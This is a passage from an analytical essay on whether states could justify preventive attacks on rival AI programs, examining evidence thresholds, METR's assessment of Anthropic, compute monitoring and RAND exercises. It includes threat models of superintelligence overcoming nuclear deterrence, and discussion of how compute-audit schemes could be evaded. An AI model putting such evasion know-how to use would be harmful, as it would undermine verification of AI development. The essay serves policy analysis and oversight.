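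So the headlines exaggerate. Planning for an attack is different from proposing one, and an exercise could persuade officials that an attack would be a mistake, much as Robert Johnson's study did for China's bomb in 1964. But the phrase "when and how" leaves out the question of whether to attack. Stokes also said at an online event that American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. This could be a way to set the standard of proof in advance, as an honest accuser should, but a government that had already decided to attack could use the same work to find out which evidence to collect.

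### What a rival could do with superintelligence

The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against the domination premise in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI, a term he uses broadly to include superintelligence, probably won't let one nuclear power conquer another.

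A country can protect itself from conquest today if some of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack and could destroy the attacker's cities. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can invade it safely. To invade a nuclear-armed enemy safely, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defense against them.

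Fearon thinks neither a disarming attack nor a perfect missile shield is likely. A disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse. Even a very clever AI system couldn't reliably estimate the attack's chance of success without real tests to learn from. The defender could also make the attack harder by adding decoys and moving weapons at random. A missile shield faces similar obstacles, and an enemy could look for ways to deliver a bomb without missiles.

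Fearon's argument does not rule out other dangers. A country with much better AI might seize marginal territory, or disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan. A scramble to protect nuclear weapons could itself be dangerous. Fearon worries most about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, but bombing one rival's data centers would do little to prevent that.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less confident that anyone can set such limits. They write that speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. They add that a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could still make a government quick to attack in a crisis. In his own chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller similarly distinguishes what AI can do from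 what leaders believe it can do.

Mueller's distinction helps explain why a government might attack but doesn't justify the attack. If Fearon is right, a leader who bombs a rival to avoid conquest has made a mistake, even if a sincere one.

Nuclear weapons also complicate the argument. If they would still deter conquest after a rival builds superintelligence, a country that falls behind in AI is fairly safe and has less reason to attack. If superintelligence would make them useless, the country has a strong reason to attack, but it has to do so beforehand, while the rival's missiles still work. A government that wants to attack because it expects nuclear deterrence to fail later therefore can't assume that the rival's weapons pose no danger now.

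### Whether the chance to act will close

The claim that time is short usually depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one. A small lead could then become a huge one. Delaney notes that chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader could use its advantage to interfere with rivals' AI programs and to build up first its economy and then its armed forces.

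But the argument also depends on how fast the explosion happens. If it took days, a rival would probably notice too late to do anything. If it took many years, others might keep up and prevent the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. According to Delaney, China would most likely have time to respond if the process took months to years. An accuser therefore needs evidence about the speed of AI progress as well as its direction.

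A lead in AI may also take a long time to turn into power. Fearon observes that even a brilliant design for a weapon has to go through factories, supply chains and military training, which involves thousands of decisions. Stokes writes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", and that a country might sometimes fail to convert it at all. These delays would give the country that is behind some time to catch up, even after its rival had AGI, and it might also steal the technology. Delaney thinks China may count on theft, though a shortage of chips could stop it from using a stolen system as well as its owner could.

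In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, ambiguous period before AGI is the greatest danger, because states will misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages everyone to cut corners on safety. He also warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it believes its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

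In 1981, Israel could at least tie its last-chance argument to a physical event, the start-up of the Osirak reactor. AI has no obvious equivalent. In almost any year, a government can say that it is about to lose the chance to stop a rival, and outsiders will struggle even more than usual to check the claim.

It isn't clear that China is racing towards superintelligence. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up the Chinese government's list of priorities, but that Chinese AI developers aren't guided by it as those in Silicon Valley are. Rendall and colleagues see no public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade China to start racing.

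### Whether an attack would work

Advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power, most of it in a limited number of big data centers that are hard to hide and not built to withstand bombs. For now this makes a program fairly easy to damage. A government that feared an attack could disperse its computers or move them underground, but that would take money and time, so even the threat of attack might slow the program down.

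An AI program depends on its researchers' knowledge as well as its computers. Bombing a data center doesn't erase that knowledge, just as bombing Iran did not erase what its engineers knew. Rendall and colleagues also expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An attack could therefore delay the danger but probably couldn't end it.

The value of that time depends on how the attacker uses it. Delaney's six months might be enough to negotiate a joint slowdown or to make progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. If the attacker used that time to race ahead, its victim would have good reason to rebuild in secret and with less caution. Iraq started a larger and better-hidden nuclear program after Israel bombed Osirak.

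Data centers have already been attacked, though for other reasons. In the first days of March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards sent drones against Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. Amazon reported structural damage and power failures. Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech* reported three damaged sites and disruption to apps and banking services.

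Analysts told The Washington Times (2026) that the United States, like Iran, had attacked data centers. Early in the war, one strike hit a center that reportedly handled payments to the Revolutionary Guards. Iran also reportedly threatened the Stargate AI data center in the Emirates if American forces bombed its electricity grid.

Iran's attacks in the Emirates and Bahrain show that commercial data centers are vulnerable and that governments will hit them in wartime, but not that an attack can stop an AI program. Iran was retaliating in a war already under way, the damaged sites provided ordinary cloud services, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

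Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three groups: protecting the target, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the potential attacker. Protecting the target can work against MAIM. Delaney notes that people who want MAIM to succeed should want data centers to be far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people. They should also not want AI companies to have the strongest possible cybersecurity, since rivals must be able to see and disrupt what the companies are doing. But weak security would also help thieves and terrorists.

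### What an attack would cost

An attack on a nuclear power complicates the earlier formula, p × H > C, because it might remove only part of the danger and might start a nuclear war. It is worthwhile only if

p × e × H > C + r × N,

where p is the probability that the rival's program will end in disaster if nobody attacks, e is the share of that danger the attack removes, and H is the harm of the disaster. On the other side, C is the ordinary cost of the attack, r is the probability that it starts a nuclear war, and N is the harm such a war would do.

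Suppose an AI disaster would do 10,000 units of harm, a nuclear war 5,000 and the attack itself 500. If the attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, its expected harm is 500 + 500, or 1,000 units. If it also halves the probability p of the disaster, it prevents p × 5,000 units of expected harm. The attack therefore prevents more harm than it does, on average, only if p is above 20 percent.

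| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Attack removes all the danger, no chance of nuclear war | 5% |
| Attack removes half the danger, no chance of nuclear war | 10% |
| Attack removes half the danger, 10% chance of nuclear war | 20% |
| Same attack, but the feared disaster is 100 times worse | 0.2% |
| Same again, but the attack also adds one percentage point to the chance of that disaster | 2.2% |

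These figures are invented, but they show where people disagree. Someone who fears domination may think it no worse than a nuclear war, and will need strong evidence to justify an attack. Someone who fears extinction, and counts all the people who might have lived, can justify an attack on a probability of one in 500. The last row limits this reasoning, as the risk of a war backfiring did in the earlier example, because an attack could make loss of control more likely by pushing AI programs into secrecy and haste.

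Nobody knows the chance that an attack would lead to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think most policymakers will, for now, dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its own territory.

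Cyberattacks are the hardest case. Governments already carry them out against one another, and they can be hard to trace, so they may be much less likely than missiles to start a war. With r close to zero and a low C, the threshold could fall so low that many suspicions would meet it. But the victim has to judge what the attacker will do next, and Delaney warns that an attack on AI systems may look more aggressive than the attacker intended because those systems are closely tied to economic and military power.

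Comparing an attack with doing nothing also makes the attack look better than it is. Governments can restrict chip exports, negotiate, share safety research, or protect their own nuclear weapons better. Each would reduce the danger at far less risk than an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that allows such sales can hardly claim to have tried everything short of an attack.

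### Where a small chance becomes a certainty

Fearon uses the name "Calvinball" for arguments in which AI can do anything that physics doesn't forbid, after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if a country disconnects its nuclear command system from outside networks, someone imagines an AI that brainwashes the officers who run it, or if the country finds a way around a missile shield, an AI that foresees this too.

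Fearon argues against starting a debate from the assumption that AI could have every imaginable ability, because no defense would then be good enough. He observes that the only rational course would be to "immediately destroy any and all work in this area, by force if necessary". Building such a system first wouldn't make sense either, since nobody could trust their own government with it.

This form of the argument repeats the error in the one-percent doctrine. Once its defenders show that a disaster is possible, they no longer consider how probable it is. The argument is worse than Cheney's rule in one respect, because it doesn't require even a one percent chance.

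Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, few people could have imagined a virus, yet biological warfare became a real danger. They are right, but they are partly answering a claim Fearon doesn't make. His chapter is about whether one country could dominate another, and he writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten people. Rendall and colleagues also argue that even someone who thinks warnings about superintelligence are probably unfounded would be foolish to ignore them. This reasoning would not support an air raid, but they use it to support safety research and cooperation, which cost little compared with war, so they don't repeat Cheney's error.

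Yudkowsky avoids the error in a different way. He wrote in *Time* that human extinction was "the obvious thing that would happen" if anyone built superintelligence under current conditions. If he is right, the evidence would meet even a very high threshold for attack. The weak point is his claim about the probability. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. A government that put the risk at one percent would need a different argument for adopting Yudkowsky's policy, and he hasn't given one.

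Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe MAIM responses that range from quiet disruption to bombing and do very different amounts of harm. A state that required stronger evidence for each harsher step would be using a stakes-sensitive threshold sensibly. But if a cyberattack failed, the state might treat a missile strike as the natural next step and launch it on the same suspicion, despite having learned nothing new about its rival's intentions.

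Stokes assumes AGI is imminent only to think through what would follow. Planners have to make such assumptions, which do no harm as long as officials remember that they are assumptions. An exercise that assumes China is about to build AGI is not evidence that this is true.

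## Why accusations about AI are hard to check

Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium, but nobody has an equivalent measurement for AI. A government that wants to justify attacking a rival's AI program has to show that the program is close to AGI, that the resulting system would be dangerous, and that the data center it plans to hit is being used for the program rather than for ordinary business.

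The attack does no good unless all three claims are true. In the last section's example, an attack that halved the danger and had a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war was worthwhile only if the chance of disaster was above 20 percent. If the accuser gives each claim a 60 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 22 percent, and the attack seems justified. At 55 percent each, the chance drops to about 17 percent, which is below the threshold. Nobody can tell 55 percent from 60 percent on questions like these, so the accuser can choose the figure it prefers.

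### How close a program is to AGI

People define AGI differently, so an accuser can pick a definition that its rival is about to meet. Testing a model can narrow the disagreement, but testing is becoming harder. Researchers working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that public models were quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research, and that these skills were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

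Companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the pace of progress at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has changed when its internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had stayed the same.

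METR has had the best outside view so far of an AI company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Including other developers' models in one of the main calculations lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, and they could explain the gap in two ways.

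The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable motive, but a state hiding a dangerous program could give the same reason. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle much either, because METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

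### Guessing from computing power

A foreign government that can't test a rival's models will probably start with computing power, which it can estimate from chip purchases, electricity use and satellite photographs. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates of the computing power used to train the company's models have typically been too high. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), his colleague Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, could do 10^26 operations in three months.

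The disclosure should make accusers more cautious, since anyone who overestimates a rival's computing power is likely to exaggerate its program. But accusers can also use it to argue that if a company can train a leading model with less computing power than outsiders thought, a country with modest data centers is harder to rule out. An accuser might then treat a lot of computing power as evidence of a secret program and refuse to be reassured by a small amount. The CIA made this mistake with Iraq's aluminum tubes when it counted a denial as further evidence of guilt.

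On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the figure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A commenter replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Even so, an inspector who watched only the biggest clusters could miss something important.

Some companies have begun to publish another measurement, pretraining loss, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before the company uses reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released his company's figures in November 2026 and suggested that laboratories use such figures to set common limits. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's, but warned that the measure leaves out what models learn in the later stage.

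That omission seems to be large. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* studied models that anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on a broad index of abilities rose over time about half as fast as they did among the best downloadable models. So a rival could stay within an agreed limit and still build much stronger AI. An accuser could also falsely charge a rival with doing this, and the rival's loss figures wouldn't refute the charge.

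### Whether the system would be dangerous

A program can be close to a worrying level of ability without being dangerous yet. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

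Anthropic was unsure how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The two versions don't contradict each other, but a hostile government with a stolen copy of the private one could present the difference as proof of deception.

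Testing a model's abilities also doesn't reveal what its owner will do with it. The risk that the owner will lose control of the model depends partly on safeguards that foreigners can't see, and the risk that a government will use it to dominate others depends on what that government decides later. The danger from Iran's uranium in 2025 also depended on a later government decision.

### What a data center is for

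A data center can train a new model one week and answer customers' questions the next, often on the same chips, whereas a plant that enriches uranium to weapons grade has few peaceful uses. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often functionally identical. Inspectors could tell them apart only by looking closely at a state's military and economic secrets, which few states would allow.

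Spending is easier to see. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But a total doesn't show how much went into building stronger models and how much into serving customers. Anthropic has started to publish a breakdown, but its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

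In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record every job their chips run and let auditors check the records. They think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. If this means 6 percent of a company's computing power, a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips could hide 30,000 of them, which, as calculated above, is about enough for a three-month training run of 10^26 operations. Auditors would need the company's own records to achieve even this accuracy, and a foreign accuser wouldn't have them.

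Without records, the accuser may have little evidence beyond the data centers themselves. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a secret AGI program. If 95 percent of countries with such a program have huge data centers, and so do 80 percent of comparable countries without one, finding huge data centers raises the chance only to about 12 percent. Satellite photographs of them mostly show that the country has an AI industry, though they may look impressive at a press conference.

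### Judging a hostile state's secret project

Anthropic invited METR's staff in, answered their questions and gave them internal data, but they still couldn't say whether the company was improving its models 1.3 times or 3 times as fast as before. A spy would work under far worse conditions. A government that claims to know how close a hostile laboratory is to AGI should have to explain how it knows this more precisely than METR knew Anthropic's pace.

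An intelligence service might do better than METR did. It has many more people than METR sent, and it can steal documents that a company would redact. It may also face an easier question, such as whether a secret program exists at all, which an intercepted order from a head of state could settle. But stolen technical data would often be as ambiguous as the data METR saw, and the service couldn't interview the researchers who produced it.

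Outsiders also sometimes underestimate a rival's AI, so a skeptic who dismisses every alarming estimate will sometimes be wrong. Outsiders overestimated the computing power behind Anthropic's models, but Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. American intelligence agencies missed most of Iraq's nuclear program in 1990, then wrongly believed it had one in 2002.

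The threat of attack makes the evidence harder to interpret. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists hiding AGI facilities among the ways to protect them from a preventive attack. So a country that only wants to keep its data centers safe may behave like one that is hiding a bid for dominance.

### Why the leader has most use for a pretext

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when AGI might tempt a state to start a preventive war. Their study for RAND looks at the politics rather than the technology. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables they use:

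- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well different preventive strategies would work
- what those strategies would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The second and third correspond roughly to the share of the danger removed and the cost of acting in the last section's formula. The first and fourth are expectations about the future. In the nuclear cases, people argued mostly about what a suspect already had or was building. With AI, a government could agree with everyone else about a rival's present systems and still attack because it expected the next ones to be more capable.

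The two researchers think an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because telling officials how powerful AGI might be can help them prepare for it but may also make them more willing to attack.

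Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely. But they find that a preventive war is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for "preventive attacks", a broader category that could include a single raid.

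The country that is behind has more to fear, but it would have to act on a forecast, against a rival that may be stronger. A country that already has AGI knows much more about what the technology can do. It may also think AGI makes an attack more likely to succeed and retaliation easier to survive.

The leader also needs a pretext more than a state that is behind, which can openly say it fears domination because that sounds defensive. A leader that attacks to keep its monopoly can't easily say so, and will probably say that the other country is careless about safety or that its government can't be trusted with such a weapon. Other governments will find it hard to contradict the leader's technical claims, because the leader knows more about AGI than anyone else.

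The leader of the country in front may also be sincere, since the people who built the first such system might have the best reasons to fear a second. And a state that is behind can have ulterior motives too, such as a territorial claim. The study concerns how likely attacks are, not why leaders would order them, so it can't show that any particular leader would be lying. It does suggest that accusations from the country in front, currently the United States, need the most careful examination.

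### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

RAND has tested how people might react to news of AGI in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. RAND says participants play senior officials on the committee that advises the American president on national security. They face a crisis, discuss options that their staffs present and recommend a response.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks the government for support, saying its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI.

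Participants had to decide whether to believe both claims. The company had an obvious interest in being believed, and a Chinese plan to build AGI in a year isn't evidence that anyone can do it. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to get AGI would have a lasting advantage. Their estimates of how much time they had depended on how each of them defined AGI.

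Their recommendations depended heavily on what they feared. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to favor slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

The most troubling finding is that participants who thought the first to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are where someone might ask whether the Chinese plan was realistic, so the belief that made strong action attractive also made it less likely that anyone would check that belief.

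"More aggressive" could mean an air raid, but it also covers measures against China's AI industry that stop far short of war. Six runs of one scenario are a small sample, and participants who believed in a first-mover advantage may have been more hawkish to begin with. The participants played only American officials, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The series has since grown, and *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, but these were about an AI-generated virus rather than a race with China.

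### The case against American laboratories

The argument for attacking China's AI program applies at least as well to America's. A Chinese official could accuse the United States using better public evidence than Washington has about China. An American company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The company has withheld most of the key evidence. Its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. American strategists write openly about dominance in AI, and a former White House official has proposed an exercise on when and how to stop China from building AGI.

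The same official would have to explain away some evidence of restraint. Kaplan writes that AI systems must not be left to improve themselves without human oversight. Anthropic says its chief executive has called for the industry to slow down, and that the company plans to give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems. A government planning a secret bid for dominance would hardly have let METR publish its findings. Beijing could still dismiss all of this evidence as a cover story.

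Delaney expects China to track American AI closely and thinks American companies probably can't keep their technical progress secret from it. But he says influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Beijing may therefore be less alarmed by American progress, and it will have less reason to attack if that skepticism lasts.

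Few Americans would accept that this evidence justifies a Chinese missile strike on data centers in Virginia. Anyone who rejects it should also reject an American attack on China that rests on evidence of the same quality. An American could answer that superintelligence would be safer in the hands of a democracy, which may be true, but the Chinese government won't agree, and it can point out that the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. Under a stakes-sensitive threshold, each government judges for itself how much harm the other's victory would do, and both will judge it to be great.

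The Beijing official's case is also strong partly because American companies have been open about their progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". If foreign governments used such figures to choose targets, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them, and the next accusation would be harder to check.

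### How two low thresholds feed each other

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a homeowner who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and knowing that the other has the same fear gives each a further reason to shoot.

Suppose that in a given year China and the United States each have a 2 percent chance of attacking the other's AI program for reasons of their own. Fear raises each government's chance of attacking by some fraction of a percentage point for every point of danger it sees in the other. If the fraction is a half, each government's chance settles at 4 percent, made up of its own 2 points and half of the other's 4. If the fraction is nine-tenths, it settles at 20 percent.

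A lower threshold makes the fraction larger, because weaker signs of danger can trigger an attack. If both governments follow the one-percent doctrine, the original 2 percent already exceeds their threshold. Each has to treat an attack by the other as certain, and both will strike if each would strike first when certain of an attack.

This example assumes that striking first helps, but a first strike on data centers often wouldn't. Schelling's homeowner is safe once the burglar is dead, but if China destroyed every large data center in the United States, American missiles would still work. Each government therefore has a strong reason to wait, which may be part of why Burdette and Demelash think war is unlikely.

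Fear is more likely to cause harm through the preparations it prompts. A government that expects sabotage may move its chips underground, restrict what its companies publish, and plant malware in its rival's networks in case it needs to respond. It may consider all of these steps defensive, but its rival will see a program being hidden and what looks like the start of an attack. If the rival's threshold for attacking is low, it may not wait to find out more.

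Some proposals try to reduce the danger without settling whose suspicions are right. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and assurance instead of the threats that MAIM relies on. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. A country that expects to survive its rival's success has less reason to attack on weak evidence. But these precautions can also cause alarm, because a country planning to attack would want data centers that could withstand retaliation too.

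## Which threshold rules resist abuse

Some governments would apply a rule about preventive attack honestly, and others would try to evade it. Suppose two governments hold the same intelligence file on a rival's AI program. One sincerely fears the program, and the other wants to cripple a competitor. A good rule would stop both from attacking on weak evidence but let the sincere one act on strong evidence.

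### The file

Both governments start with a 10 percent prior that the rival is secretly trying to build superintelligence. Two independent inspections follow, and each catches 90 percent of real programs and clears 90 percent of innocent ones. Those rates are optimistic for AI, since even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, couldn't publish most of its best evidence. One inspection finds signs of a secret program and the other finds nothing. The two results cancel out, so the chance of a secret program is still 10 percent.

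We can count a rule's errors across 1,000 hypothetical suspects like this one, of which 100 have a secret program and 900 are innocent.

| Result of two inspections | Real programs | Innocent suspects | Chance of a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| One positive, one clean | 18 | 162 | 10% |
| Both clean | 1 | 729 | 0.14% |

A government that attacks only after two positive findings misses 19 percent of the real programs and attacks one percent of the innocent suspects. If it attacks after one positive finding out of two, it misses one percent of the programs and attacks 19 percent of the innocent suspects. With only one inspection, a one percent threshold leads it to attack all 900 innocent suspects, because even a clean result doesn't bring the probability of a program below one percent.

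Requiring the second finding spares 162 innocent suspects but lets 18 more real programs escape attack. In the earlier example, an attack on an AI program did 1,000 units of harm on average, counting the risk of nuclear war, and prevented 5,000 by halving the danger of a disaster. If every real program would end in that disaster, attacking all 180 suspects with mixed results would do 180,000 units of harm and prevent 90,000, so the stricter rule would be better. But if the disaster were three times as bad, the same attacks would prevent 270,000 units, and the stricter rule would allow more harm than it prevented. A government might sincerely believe the larger figure or merely claim it to justify an attack.

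An accuser may control the estimates of the threat's harm, its probability and the cost of acting, as well as the description of the target and the timing. The six rules below differ mainly in how many of these inputs they let the accuser control.

### A floor under small probabilities

Governments could agree to ignore any threat whose probability is below a fixed floor, say one percent. Nobody could then justify a war by citing a one-in-a-million threat, however terrible. But a threat judged 10 percent likely is well above the floor, so governments would need another rule to decide whether to attack. A government that attacked whenever a threat was above the floor would be following the one-percent doctrine.

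An opportunistic state can meet a one-percent threshold by starting with a 50 percent prior probability that a suspect has a weapons program. Its estimate then stays above one percent even after two clean inspections, so it can attack every innocent suspect.

An accuser can also change how it describes the threat. Suppose 20 hostile countries each have a half percent chance of hiding a program. Each is below the floor, but the chance that at least one is hiding a program is 9.5 percent. Someone who wants to ignore a danger can do the reverse, by splitting a 2 percent threat into four scenarios of half a percent each and dismissing them one at a time. Applying the floor to each country separately would block the accuser's version of the trick, because an attack has to target a particular country.

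### Expected cost, with the dangers of attacking

The earlier formula for an attack on an AI program leaves out the chance, b, that the attack itself brings on the disaster. With b included, an attack is worthwhile only when

p × e × H > C + r × N + b × H.

Dividing both sides by e × H gives the threshold:

p > (C + r × N) / (e × H) + b / e.

The other letters mean what they did before, so e is the share of the danger that the attack removes and r × N is the expected harm from nuclear war. Only the first part of the threshold shrinks as the claimed harm grows.

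With the earlier numbers and a one percent chance of backfiring, the threshold is 20 percent plus 2 percent, or 22 percent. The sincere government's file puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent, so it doesn't attack. The opportunist announces that the disaster would be three times as bad, which lowers its threshold to 8.7 percent and allows it to attack.

If the chance of backfiring is 5 percent instead, the second part of the threshold is already 10 percent, and no claim about harm can make the file strong enough to justify an attack. The rule can therefore strongly resist exaggerated stakes, provided that the opportunist doesn't also supply the estimate of the chance of backfiring. An opportunist that does can deny that an attack could backfire, claim a disaster 150 times as bad, and attack even the suspects that passed both inspections.

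The estimate of b would be safer coming from someone who would suffer if the attack went wrong, such as an ally within range of the rival's missiles. Such an ally might overestimate the danger of attacking, and some real programs would be missed as a result.

### Imminence

A strict imminence requirement would bar both governments from acting on the file, or even on two positive findings, because training a model isn't an armed attack. In the example, this rule spares all 900 innocent suspects and misses all 100 real programs. An opportunist gains nothing under it by claiming that the harm would be enormous.

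The rule can be abused only through timing. If it also allows a strike at the last chance to stop a threat, an opportunist can claim that the last chance is now, as governments have done with nuclear programs.

A strict imminence requirement is riskiest if a rival's superintelligence would leave its victims unable to respond. Anyone who applies the requirement to AI accepts that risk in exchange for protection against pretexts for attack.

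### A fixed standard of proof

Governments could instead require the same evidence for every attack, whatever the stakes. The standard could be a probability, such as 90 percent, or a list of findings, such as two positive inspections out of two. With a 10 percent prior, these two standards are equivalent, because two positive inspections raise the probability to exactly 90 percent.

A rule that sets a fixed probability and a rule that sets a fixed list of evidence can give different results when an opportunist chooses the prior. If the prior is 50 percent, a single positive finding raises the probability to 90 percent, but a rule that requires two findings is still not met. A fixed list of evidence is therefore harder to manipulate than a fixed probability, though it is cruder, because it requires the same evidence against a peaceful neighbor as against a proven cheat.

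The list must limit the number of inspections and require independent findings. If the accuser may keep inspecting until it has two positive findings, an innocent suspect has an 8 percent chance of failing within five inspections and a 26 percent chance within ten. Two agencies that rely on the same defector or the same satellite photographs have made only one finding, and an accuser that counts it twice will attack 10 percent of innocent suspects instead of one percent.

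Under the correctly worded rule, neither government can attack on the mixed file. But the rule also misses 19 real programs in every hundred. A real example of such a miss is Syria's reactor, which Bush declined to bomb for lack of proof that it was part of a weapons program.

### Triggers that governments agree in advance

Disputes about probability might matter less if governments agreed in advance on a measurable limit and allowed force only when a country crossed it. OpenAI's recent proposal for limits on AI shows how hard it is to find such a measure. The proposal concerns restraint by companies, and OpenAI did not suggest attacking laboratories that broke the rules, but a government setting a threshold for force would need the same kind of measure.

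In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better for both.

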